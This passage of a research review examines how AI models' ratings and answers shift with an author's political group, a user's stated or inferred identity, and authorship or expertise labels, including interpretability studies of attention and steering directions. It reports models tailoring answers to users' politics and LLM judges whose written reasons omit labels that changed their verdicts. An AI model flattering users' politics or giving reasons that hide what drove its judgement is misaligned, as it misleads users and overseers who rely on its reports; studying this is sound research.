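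GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are newer and much more capable than GPT-4o, and both had larger interactions. One older model is too few to establish a trend, but the comparison does not suggest that the effect disappears as models improve.

As a deliberate exception, Loi paired the AfD, Germany's far-right party, with Junge Liberale, having placed both on the same side of the debate over the debt brake. A model that lowered its rating by the same amount for every source that argued against its own side would rate these two alike on both texts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

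That leaves at least two possibilities. The model may associate the parties with more specific priorities than Loi's division into two sides allowed, for example public debt for Junge Liberale and mostly other subjects for the AfD. Or it may respond to the AfD's reputation in a way that has little to do with fiscal policy. The experiments in Austria and Spain don't settle the question, because the names of the Freedom Party and Abascal, both from the radical right, also had the most negative effects there.

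### What the missing blind condition leaves open

The preregistered study had no blind condition, so it cannot show whether a gap between names comes from a bonus for one name or a penalty for the other. This does not affect the interaction, which depends only on the gaps.

If GPT-6 Sol would have rated the national-security argument about 0.64 without a signature, CODEPINK's name lowered the rating by 0.28. If it would have rated the unsigned argument about 0.36, College Republicans' name raised the rating by 0.28. The first seems more likely because the model doubted in its evaluation that CODEPINK wrote the argument, but the ratings fit both. The first case would involve undue suspicion of a source and the second undue trust, so they would call for different corrections.

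Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning for Lindner was that a speaker who argues against his usual position deserves extra credit. Loi thinks this is sometimes sound, and proposes norms for when a model should apply it. But without a blind score, there is also no way to test whether models do apply it, because an unexpected speaker can't be compared with no speaker at all. Two similar scores, such as 0.742 and 0.721 for the civil-rights argument, could mean that neither name had any effect, or that both names raised the score, CODEPINK's because the argument suited the group and College Republicans' because it did not.

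## How the user's stated identity changes a model's judgement

The experiments with named authors did not describe the person asking for the rating. Törnberg and Schimmel instead named no author, kept each question fixed and varied only what the asker disclosed. In April 2026 they put three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. One questionnaire was the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz of 62 statements, and the other two came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

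Pew's survey data show how Democrats and Republicans answered 1,540 of the questions, so the researchers could check which party's supporters a model's answer was closer to. They used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the response scale to match another. The table covers the 500 questions on which the parties differed most.

| Who the asker claims to be | Questions on which the six models were closer to Democrats |
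|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| University AI researcher | Within 5 points of the figure with no description |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative label lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model was then closer to Republicans on most questions. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which reason before they answer, had the lowest shares, at 14% to 15%. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved from left of centre to right of centre. The sixth, GPT-4o, moved from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to +2 and stayed left of centre.

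These answers show that one sentence about the user can reverse the side a model takes on an opinion question. They are not evidence that a model would grade an argument differently for a conservative user.

### Why the conservative label moved answers further

Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the conservative label moved answers eight times as far as the progressive one. They argue that models already expect an undescribed asker to want left-leaning answers, so learning that the asker is a Democrat changes little. To test this, they took the 30 most partisan questions and had each model state which option the asker wanted to hear before giving its own answer. When the asker was not described, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. They picked the Democrats' option 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

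The 75% could also reflect the models' own opinions. A model that considers the Democratic answer correct may assume that a researcher wants the correct answer, and so guess that the asker wants the Democratic one. When models were asked to rate the politics of an asker who had not been described, the average was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint, and a centrist has no obvious reason to want Democratic answers three-quarters of the time.

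Other askers provide a better test of whether models lean left mainly to please an imagined academic. If so, their answers should move well to the right for anyone else. On the same 30 questions, answers moved away from the Democrats' by 0.035 for "an ordinary American" and 0.032 for a retiree, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. They barely changed for a student. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the left lean would disappear with a neutral asker, and judging by these figures, most of it would probably remain.

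Much of the asymmetry arises because the share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats had less room to rise than to fall. With no description of the user, that share was already at least 70%, so it could rise by at most 30 points but fall by 70 or more. Rough estimates from the midpoints of the ranges in the table suggest that the progressive label produced about 58% of the possible rise and the conservative label about 61% of the possible fall, so their effects were almost equal relative to the room available.

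The eightfold ratio comes from average distances (0.081 against 0.010) and is unstable because the smaller number is close to zero. When the researchers added three more runs of the main conditions, the average leftward shift was 0.000, which leaves no meaningful ratio. Distance from Democrats also doesn't capture some leftward movement, because a model that already answers like a typical Democrat gets no closer to Democrats by moving further left, and may end up further away. That could be why the share of answers closer to Democrats rose by 10 to 17 points while the average distance hardly changed.

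Törnberg and Schimmel also point to a correlation across the six models. Those that leaned further left with no description moved further right for the conservative (r = 0.80). They take this as a sign of accommodation, since a model with firm left-wing convictions ought to resist. But a change from a baseline tends to correlate with that baseline even when nothing connects the two. Let B be a model's left lean with no description and A its left lean under the conservative label, so that the shift is B − A. If A and B are unrelated across models, then

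correlation between B and (B − A) = σ_B / √(σ_B² + σ_A²)

where σ is the spread across models. Equal spreads would give a correlation of 0.71 by arithmetic alone. In the table, the range under the conservative label is about four times as wide as the range with no description, which would shrink the built-in part to about 0.23, though the researchers' correlation used distances and not shares. Having only six models is at least as serious a problem. The 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from just below zero to 0.98.

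A model may also simply read "As a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect.

### Identity and opinion as separate influences

In a study from August 2026, Fu and colleagues measured the effects of a user's identity and stated opinion separately. They built 450 policy dilemmas and paired each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. One item reported that a city's new minimum wage had raised low-paid workers' earnings by 20% and that 12% of small businesses had moved to neighbouring areas. Thirteen models commented on the items when given the user's identity, the user's opinion, both, or neither. The identities were nine groups from Pew's typology of American voters. The opinions were paragraphs arguing for one side, for instance by calling the departing businesses a warning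 sign. A panel of three models then scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

All 13 models moved towards the side they associated with the user's group, even when the user expressed no opinion. The table shows how much each model's responses differed between right-leaning and left-leaning users, and between right-leaning and left-leaning opinions.

| Model | Gap from identity alone | Gap from opinion alone |
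|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative number means that Kimi K2.5 leaned left when the user made a right-wing case and right when the user made a left-wing one. It would therefore have scored well on a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions. GLM-4.7 showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 14.4 from identity and little response to opinions. Across all 13 models, those that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

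The design makes that contrast hard to interpret. Each "identity" was a whole profile. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives includes their restrictive views on abortion and their preference for military strength over diplomacy, so the models received many of the group's opinions along with its name. In the example Fu and colleagues print, the system prompt also tells the model that it is writing for a user with this background, which comes close to asking for a tailored answer. The identity also appeared in the system prompt, while the opinion appeared in the user's message, so a model that gives system prompts more weight would look more sensitive to identity for that reason alone. Fu and colleagues moved the identity for one model and the opinion for another, using 30 items each, and both effects remained. Position is therefore not the whole cause for those two models, but the ranking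 of all 13 could still change.

When a prompt gave both the user's identity and their opinion, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. The shifts from each signal alone added up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points. The combined shift was smaller partly because these averages ignore direction and include users whose opinion went against their group's. If, hypothetically, identity moves a comment by 4 points and opinion by 3, the total is 7 when they agree and 1 when they conflict, for an average of 4. But the combined shift was also smaller than the sum when identity and opinion agreed, probably because a comment that already takes the user's side has little room to move further.

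When users stated both an identity and an opinion, almost every model moved towards the opinion. Among the exceptions, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right and gpt-oss-120b moved 6.8 when a user from the group Pew calls Committed Conservatives argued for a left-wing position. These models gave more weight to what such a person usually thinks than to what this person had just written. Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes, because the judges agreed with one another less in this condition. The pattern still resembles DeepSeek's treatment of a Chinese author who supports Taiwan's independence, since in both cases the person who disagrees with their own group is at a disadvantage.

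The comments also showed fewer visible signs of slant when the model knew the user's identity than when it knew their opinion. The judges found that 18% of comments treated one position as the only defensible one when the model knew neither, compared with 30% when it knew the user's identity and 38% when it knew their opinion. The share of comments that omitted one side's facts rose from 9% to 20% with identity and 28% with opinion. A user who has stated no view and reads a comment that seems fairly balanced is unlikely to notice that it leans towards their group.

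Giving a model a persona of its own, even a centrist one, changes where it starts politically but does little to stop it from following the user. Fu and colleagues tried a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing persona on five models. The persona explained 11% to 25% of the variation in the comments' political position, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could move them. None of the three personas was a neutral adviser told to treat all users alike, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether that would help.

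### Which identities change the answer

Newer models also adapt their answers to the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, preceded by one of 2,700 invented user biographies. Each biography stated the user's ideology, race, gender, age and level of education. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, or 15% to 37% of the scale's range. The other models with enough usable answers fell in between.

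The remaining attributes hardly mattered. Among the open-weight models, ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and no other attribute accounted for more than 2%. Race, age and education predict how people vote, at least in the United States, so the models either drew few political conclusions from them or did not act on those conclusions.

The user's stated identity also affected whether a model answered at all. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and it failed more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had no better option than to exclude it from this part of the analysis, but their averages therefore don't reflect this difference between the two groups.

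Nationality had a much weaker effect than ideology in a study of international conflicts. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios in which one country commits a possible crime under international law against another, then swapped the countries. They asked seven open-weight models to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. In a side experiment, the user claimed to be a law student from the aggressor country, from the target country, or with no stated nationality.

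To measure favouritism, Abboud and colleagues compared the answers given to users from the two countries. They scored each pair of answers +1 if the difference favoured each user's own country, −1 if it favoured the other country, and 0 if it favoured neither. The models' average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and only Qwen3.5-397B's 0.12 was statistically significant. For that model, 21% of pairs favoured the user's own country and 9% favoured the other. The answers often differed in other ways, but they differed about as much when compared with answers given to a law student of no stated nationality. Much of the difference may therefore come simply from changing the prompt.

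Several differences could explain why the user's nationality had less effect than a party label. International law gives a model firmer standards than a survey question about taxes does. A law student might also want a sound analysis more than a patriotic one. And "conservative", unlike "from Armenia", describes a set of opinions. Germani and Spitale did find large effects when they changed an author's nationality, so nationality may matter much more when it describes the author instead of the user, though the tasks and models differed too much for a direct comparison.

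### When the user makes the argument

In all these experiments the user asked for an answer. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) studied users who try to persuade the model, which is a closer test of whether a user's group changes how a model receives an argument. Four Qwen and Llama models first gave their views on propositions from the Political Compass Test. Each then talked for five turns with a simulated user, played by another model, who defended a position. A panel of models judged whether the response adopted the user's argument, meaning that it endorsed it without serious reservations.

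In the most informative version, the researchers assigned the user's political orientation and position independently. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching. With the position fixed, the models adopted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users' (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 15.7). The table shows adoption after the fifth turn for two of the five orientations.

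| User's orientation | Defending the progressive position | Defending the conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |

The position a user argued for mattered more than the user's stated political orientation. Across all users, the models adopted 68.4% of arguments for progressive positions and 26.7% of arguments for conservative ones. But left-wing users did better than right-wing users even when defending conservative positions. Sycophancy towards the user would not produce this difference, because it should help both groups equally.

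However, the experiment cannot show that the users' group caused the gap. The simulated users never stated their politics, so a model could infer them only from the reasons the users gave, and those reasons differed even though the conclusion was the same. A radical-right user might appeal to national hierarchy, an argument a model could reject on its merits no matter who made it. Even between ordinary left and right, the models may have found the argument about workers more convincing than the one about the state. To isolate the effect of the group, Elbouanani and colleagues would need to send identical messages and change only a sentence in which the user claims to be liberal or conservative.

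This also helps explain why the results for conservative users differed so much between the two kinds of study. A stated label indicates which answers the user would probably like, and the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study largely gave those answers. A right-wing argument also contains premises that a model can dispute. The studies also differed in the models they used, since Elbouanani and colleagues tested none of the proprietary systems whose answers moved so far to the right for a self-described Republican.

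Elbouanani and colleagues further trained two of the models on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with its own models, using articles on the same 52,304 subjects. For Qwen3-8B, the advantage of left-wing users was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 8.6 and 0.1. Which arguments a model favours thus depends partly on the political text it was trained on, and a moderate amount of extra training can change it.

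### Politics the user never states

Few people tell a chatbot their ideology, but a model may guess it from their questions. The best evidence on how this affects its answers comes from real users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, mostly about coursework and daily life. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes, with and without a student's conversation history. The students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation was to their own views, without being told which ones drew on their history.

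Having the history made no significant difference on average, but it mattered when the model had worked out the student's politics. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their views at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. In those cases, explanations written with the history were roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points (8% to 17% of the scale) closer to the student's views than when the model could not tell. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, one label moved an answer by an estimated 8% to 19% of the scale, taking half the gap between liberal and conservative users as a rough measure. The two experiments measured different things, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but they give no reason to think that a correctly guessed identity has less influence than a stated one.

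It is less clear that identity caused the change. A student whose politics are evident from two weeks of messages has probably expressed opinions in them, so the history mixes identity with opinion, which Fu and colleagues separated. The same students also judged both the model's guess and its explanations, and someone who is generous about one may be generous about the other. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study had only 38 people.

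When a memory feature summarises a user's past conversations, it may give the model something closer to a stated identity. Jain and colleagues also measured how often models found no fault with users whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. The full conversation history raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 12 percentage points, while a short profile drawn from the same history raised it by 45. Neither changed the rate for GPT-5.1 significantly. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which may account for some of the difference. The advice was about personal life, not politics, but the result suggests that a summary of who the user is can influence a model more than the conversations behind it.

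A user's vocabulary may also be a clue to their politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same policy questions in each side's language, for example using "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for proprietary ones. A model may infer from "illegal immigrants" that the user is conservative, but it may also respond to the phrase's suggestion of lawbreaking, as human survey respondents might. A researcher could separate these two explanations by putting the loaded term in an earlier, unrelated message and then asking the policy question in neutral words.

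### Varying the author, the user and the text together

None of the experiments described so far varies the author's group, the user's group and the content of the text independently. Loi varied the author and the text but gave the model no description of the user. Törnberg and Schimmel varied the user but named no author. In Elbouanani and colleagues' debates, the user is also the author, so the two always belong to the same group.

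This gap matters because the main hypotheses make different predictions only when all three vary. Let s be the author's side, u the user's side and t the side that the text supports, each coded as +1 for right and −1 for left. Leaving aside the separate effects of author, user and text, the average rating is

Y = m + a·(s × t) + b·(u × t) + c·(s × u) + d·(s × u × t)

where m is the overall average. Each product of two codes is +1 when the two sides match and −1 when they do not. If the model judged content alone, a, b, c and d would all be zero.

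Cohen's first welfare study has the same structure, with the student as the user and the party that backed the plan as the author. We can therefore calculate all four numbers for people from his eight group averages, which are on a seven-point scale.

| Term | The rating rises when | Explanation it would support | Cohen's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The author's usual position matches the text | Source-position fit | −0.45 |
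| b | The text supports the user's side | Sycophancy about the issue | 0.01 |
| c | The author and the user are on the same side | Siding with the user's group | 1.28 |
| d | Fit counts for more with right-wing users than with left-wing ones | Different standards for different users | −0.03 |

For the students, c was much larger than the other values. Although b was near zero, they may still have had an ideological preference, since one appeared in Cohen's later studies when no party was named.

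The evidence on models looks different, but it comes from studies with incomplete designs. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument a low rating when it appeared under an anti-war group's name, which suggests that *a* is positive. The shift towards conservative answers for conservative askers suggests that *b* is positive too, at least for opinions. None of these studies measured *c*. If a model answers by predicting what the user would say, it should behave as people do and show a large positive *c*, and *b* might disappear when the author is named, as it did for Cohen's students. If the model only avoids contradicting the user on the issue, *b* should stay positive whoever signs the text, and *c* should be close to zero.

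Suppose a conservative user asks a model to rate the strength of a right-wing argument signed by a left-wing group. Fit predicts a lower rating because the source is unexpected, and siding with the user's group also predicts a lower rating because the source is an opponent. Sycophancy about the issue predicts a higher rating because the argument matches the user's politics. Changing the user to a liberal distinguishes the first two explanations. Fit still predicts a lower rating, but siding with the user's group now predicts a higher one because the source is an ally.

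Such an experiment should also include an unsigned version of each text and a prompt that doesn't describe the user. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right that models respond as if to a particular person when the prompt describes no one, then Loi's ratings already contain a hidden value of u, and some of what looks like a preference between authors could be sycophancy toward that assumed user.

The experiment would need few ratings per text. Each of the four terms is estimated from all eight combinations, so with n independent ratings per combination, its standard error is σ/√(8n). With 20 ratings per combination, or 160 in total, and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error would be about 0.008, small enough to detect a term of 0.03. Finding texts would take more work. Testing one pair of arguments about the debt brake would show only how a model treats that pair, so the researchers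 would need dozens of pairs, each with a left-wing and a right-wing group that could plausibly have signed either text.

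## What models' explanations and internal states show about the effect

When a name changes a rating, at least four causes could be at work, and they call for different remedies.

The first possible mechanism is association. During pretraining, a model learns which words tend to appear near a name. If writers mostly mention a party alongside criticism, its name could make a low score more likely even when the prompt mentions the party but doesn't present it as the author. The second is inference about the source, in which the model predicts what such a speaker would say and compares the text with that prediction. The third is accommodation of the user, in which an author's name affects the score because of what the user probably thinks of that author. The last is a general bias for or against the author, which would raise or lower the score of everything under that name by the same amount,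 including a solution to an arithmetic problem.

| Cause | Does the effect vary with the text? | Does it vary with the user? | Would an invented group produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned association | Yes, with the topic | No | No |
| Inference about the source | Yes, with the position taken | No | Yes, if the prompt gives the group's views |
| Accommodation of the user | Possibly | Yes | Yes, if the user's attitude to it is clear |
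| General liking or dislike | No | No | No |

These causes overlap, since a model can only infer what an anti-war group would say from text it has learned. Comparing two opposing arguments on the same topic helps to separate the causes. A simple association between a party and public debt should shift both arguments' scores in the same direction, while inference about what the party would say should favour the argument that suits it.

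Besides the ratings, researchers can study the reasons a model writes for its judgement and the numbers it computes while producing that judgement.

### How often judges mention a label that changed their verdict

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested the written reasons of LLM judges, which are language models used to score or compare texts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, and briefly explain each choice. After the two texts, the prompt included an invented sentence about each, for example that a human expert had written the first and an unknown source had produced the second. The researchers then swapped these descriptions without moving the texts, and calculated two measures.

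Verdict shift rate = share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text with labels (a, b) − the same share with labels (b, a)

Cue acknowledgement rate = share of written reasons that mention the label

GPT-4o picked the first answer in 62% of pairs when that answer had the expert label and in 44% when the other answer had it. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72% of pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped. Neither model ever mentioned a label in the reasons it gave.

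The paper describes the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the calculation gives a net figure, so opposite flips cancel out, as in the index that Chen and colleagues used for parliamentary votes. Small shifts, such as GPT-4o's 4-point preference for "human" over "AI" answers to the factual questions, are also unreliable with only 100 pairs. If five verdicts flipped, chance alone would make them all go the same way one time in 16.

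*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used six models as judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The models sometimes mentioned a label, but they did not reliably do so when the label had changed their verdicts.

| Judge and task | Label | Verdict shift | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
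| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 points | 46% |
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Male or female author | 2 points | 0% |

An honest judge would have to mention the label only when it changed the verdict, and many verdicts would be the same without it. When swapping the labels flips a verdict, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one the judge would have given with no labels. The share of verdicts changed by the labels is therefore at least half the shift rate. For Claude 3 Haiku on the dated stories, that is at least 35% of verdicts, yet the model never mentioned the dates.

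Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half of its explanations for factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels had almost no net effect on its choices. Changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, and the count of mentions would also include remarks that ethnicity is irrelevant. Either way, how often a judge mentions a label is a poor guide to how much the label affects its choices.

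The models' explanations resemble those of the students in Cohen's welfare experiments, who credited the policy's details and played down their party's influence. But the students were asked directly about influence, while the models only had to explain why the chosen text was better, which invites comments on its clarity or completeness. Leaving the label out of a short answer is weaker evidence of unreliability than denying that it mattered. For a closer comparison, researchers could ask the judge after each verdict how much the label had mattered.

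### Explanations that do cite the source

Some models bring up the source without being asked. Claude Sonnet 4 cited the mismatch between Esken and the debt brake, DeepSeek cited the expected views of a Chinese author, and GPT-6 Sol questioned whether CODEPINK had written the argument it was given. In those experiments the source had known views on the subject of the text, which gave the models something to comment on. A date is weak evidence of a story's quality. Across all labels and judges in the follow-up by Marioriyad and colleagues, judges mentioned the label in 10% of their reasons for factual answers and 2% for stories, even though the labels shifted verdicts more for stories (by an average of 23 points, against 18 for factual answers).

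Even when a model's explanation cites the source, it still needs to be checked against the model's judgments in other cases. If Claude's stated reason for marking Esken down were right, her score should have risen when the argument was for reform, but it hardly did. Törnberg and Schimmel's probe calls for the same caution, because it asked models to state what answer the asker wanted, and what a model states may not be what produced its answer.

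### Attention and uncertainty under human and AI labels

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens inside a model as it rates a labelled text. The study used 150 health questions, each with one answer by a human professional and one by GPT-4o. Either answer could be labelled "human-authored" or "AI-generated". Forty people without medical training each rated 12 answers for trustworthiness on a five-point scale while a camera tracked their eyes. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task.

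People rated answers labeled as human-written 3.80 on average and those labeled as AI-written 3.67. The actual author made a bigger difference, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62. All eight models also rated answers higher under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

The researchers then examined six open-weight models. When a language model computes its next token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes. Sun and colleagues added up the weights in the model's last layer, just before it produced its rating, and compared the label with the answer:

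Density = total attention on a region / number of tokens in that region

Log ratio = log(density of the label / density of the answer)

The label consistently received more attention per token than the answer, and the difference was greater when the label said "human". People also looked at the label more often when it said "human", and at the answer more often when the label said "AI".

The ratio can be positive even when the answer gets more attention in total than the label, because it compares attention per token. In an invented example, a five-token label gets 5% of the attention and a 300-token answer gets 60%. The label gets 1% per token and the answer 0.2%, so the log ratio is about 1.6, although the answer gets twelve times as much attention in total. Answers also contain many words such as "the" and "of" that get little attention, which lowers the answers' average per token.

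Sun and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the label with a meaningless placeholder, "[TAG]". The placeholder drew more attention than either real label, so attention may reflect how odd or prominent a label is rather than how much the model relies on it.

Their measure of uncertainty is more informative. A model assigns a probability p to each of the five possible ratings, and the entropy of those probabilities is

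E = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one rating and about 1.6 when it spreads it evenly over all five. It was about the same with the human label and the placeholder, but higher with the AI label. The models therefore became less certain because of the words "AI-generated", not because a label was present. This makes the AI label the more likely source of the difference, though lower certainty does not necessarily mean a lower score. Sun and colleagues describe both measures as correlates of the models' judgements, not causes.

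The question the model is asked seems to matter here too. *Label Over Logic* also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, but asked how logically sound a comment was. There, authorship labels had a small overall effect, but no two labels differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. The source is relevant to whether to trust medical advice but not to whether an inference is valid, so the same model may reasonably use the label only for the first question. The two studies also used different subjects and texts, which could also explain the difference in results.

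### Changing the internal state and watching the score

Researchers have to change a model's internal state to show that it causes the effect. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inside the Unfair Judge* for several kinds of label, one of which named a social group. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine standard tests and had seven models score the answers from 1 to 10. Some versions of each answer were identical except for a note at the end, such as "provided by a known extremist" or "provided by an LGBTQ+ advocate".

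The table shows how these two notes changed the average score from Llama 3.1 8B, which was 5.84 without a note.

| Questions | LGBTQ+ advocate | Known extremist |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | +0.02 | −0.55 |
| Biomedical research | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| Common sense | −0.12 | −0.77 |
| Social reasoning | −0.46 | −1.86 |
| Social stereotypes | −0.50 | −2.03 |
| All nine tests | −0.19 | −0.94 |

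A solution to a mathematics problem has no political position, so the drop of 0.55 cannot come from a mismatch between the author's politics and the argument. It suggests a general dislike of the label, or a guess that extremists are unreliable about everything. The topic also matters, because the drop is almost four times as large on questions about stereotypes, where an extremist's views are relevant. The experiment had no neutral author note for comparison. If "provided by a teacher" also lowered scores slightly, part of each drop would come from adding any note.

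Xu and colleagues checked whether people would mark the same answers down. Three graduate students rated the versions with and without the social-group note as practically equal (2.98, where 3 means no difference). But the students compared the two versions side by side and could see that the answers were the same, while the models scored one version at a time. People who saw only the extremist's answer might have been harsher.

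Each layer of the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers recorded this state just before the model gave its score, with and without the note, and subtracted one from the other. They used pairs in which the note had moved the score by at least two points. For the extremist label, five directions in the 4,096-dimensional space accounted for 87% of the variation in these differences.

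They then edited the hidden state of answers that had no note at all:

new state = old state + α × v

where v is the main direction they had found and α sets how far to push. Pushing along the extremist direction moved scores by an average of 2.65 points. A push of the same strength in a random direction moved them by 0.28, and pushing along directions taken from other kinds of label, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer, moved them by 1.04. The model's response to the extremist label therefore seems to combine a reaction that it shares with other bad signs and something more specific.

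This is good evidence that the direction can control the score, but weaker evidence that the note normally works this way, because the researchers chose α to make the shift as large as possible within certain limits. The note itself moved scores by only 1.45 points in the same test. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to change scores, not that this is how the model normally changes them.

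They also tried the reverse, subtracting the direction from answers that did carry a damaging note. This closed 52% to 62% of the gap to the original scores, and 45% to 54% on answers not used to find the direction. They report these results for notes about unhappy reviewers, missing citations and unreviewed AI text, but not for the social-group label, so nobody yet knows whether the extremist penalty can be undone this way.

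Hidden states can also reveal an effect that is missing from the written reason. A simple statistical model, given only the hidden state, could rank answers by the risk that a damaging cue would lower their score. On three tests it wasn't trained on, it ranked a random affected answer above a random unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text.

### Expert labels compared with group labels

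Models also respond to a speaker's rank. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line saying which answer a person of one of four ranks favoured. With no endorsement, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of medical exam questions correctly. The table shows how endorsements changed its accuracy.

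| Who endorsed the answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The physician's wrong answers also made the model more certain, lowering its entropy by 0.26. A first-year student's support for the right answer hurt the model's performance more than support for a wrong one. Two Gemma models showed the same reversal on these questions, losing 8 to 9 points. A low-ranking endorser can push a model away from the endorsed answer, much as the names of opposing leaders pushed voters away in Nicholson's study.

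Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are no better protected than others. Their method does not really test this, because they read the probabilities of the answer letters without giving the models a chance to reason. The ranking also did not always hold. On mathematics questions, Qwen 2.5 14B became more accurate after a wrong endorsement from anyone, including a professor.

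Their intervention used a direction based on writing style. They had the same correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a school pupil, with no label on either, and took the average difference between the hidden states. Subtracting this direction made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong answer, and adding it made them more likely to follow someone of low rank. The label "physician" and an expert's writing style apparently affect the model through some of the same internal features. A political party's name and its typical vocabulary may also share a representation, but no one has tested this.

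A physician is a better guide than a student on any medical question, so a model can apply one ranking of expertise throughout. Political parties have no such order, because whether "Green" should raise or lower a score, if it should do either, depends on the claim and on who is asking.

That difference affects what to look for inside a model. Suppose the score depends roughly linearly on the hidden state h, so that score ≈ w · h + a constant, and that naming source s on text t moves the state by v(s, t). Then

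cue effect on text t ≈ w · [v(L, t) − v(R, t)]

If each name moved the model's internal state in the same way for every text, its effect would also be the same for every text. A single "dislike" direction therefore cannot explain a result like GPT-6 Sol's, where the source's name mattered for one argument and hardly at all for the other. The movement has to depend on what the text argues. Real models are not exactly linear, but nonlinearity is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

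### What carries over to political groups

Most of this evidence is about authorship, dates or expertise. Some labels named social groups, such as women or Black authors, but the only ones that suggest a political stance are "LGBTQ+ advocate" and "known extremist", and the latter is as much an insult as an affiliation. No study here examined a model's internal states while it judged an argument attributed to a political party.

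Of these results, the unreliability of models' written reasons generalizes best to party cues. It appeared with several kinds of label, in models from different companies, and in both directions. A party-cue study should therefore never measure the party's influence by counting how often models mention it. The rates do not generalize, because they ranged from 0% to 76% depending on the model, the label and the task. A model's preference for human over AI authors also does not indicate how it treats Greens and conservatives.

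The methods of these internal studies are easier to reuse than their numerical results. Researchers could take an open-weight model that shows a clear interaction and compare how a group's name moves the hidden state on two opposing arguments. If the effect comes from general dislike of the group, the movement should be the same on both. If it comes from an inference about the source, the movement should differ on the argument that the group would not be expected to make. Researchers could then subtract each movement from the hidden state, with a random direction of equal length as a control, to test whether the movement causes the change in score. Repeating the test with a liberal and then a conservative user would show whether the movement also depends on who is asking, which none of these studies measured.

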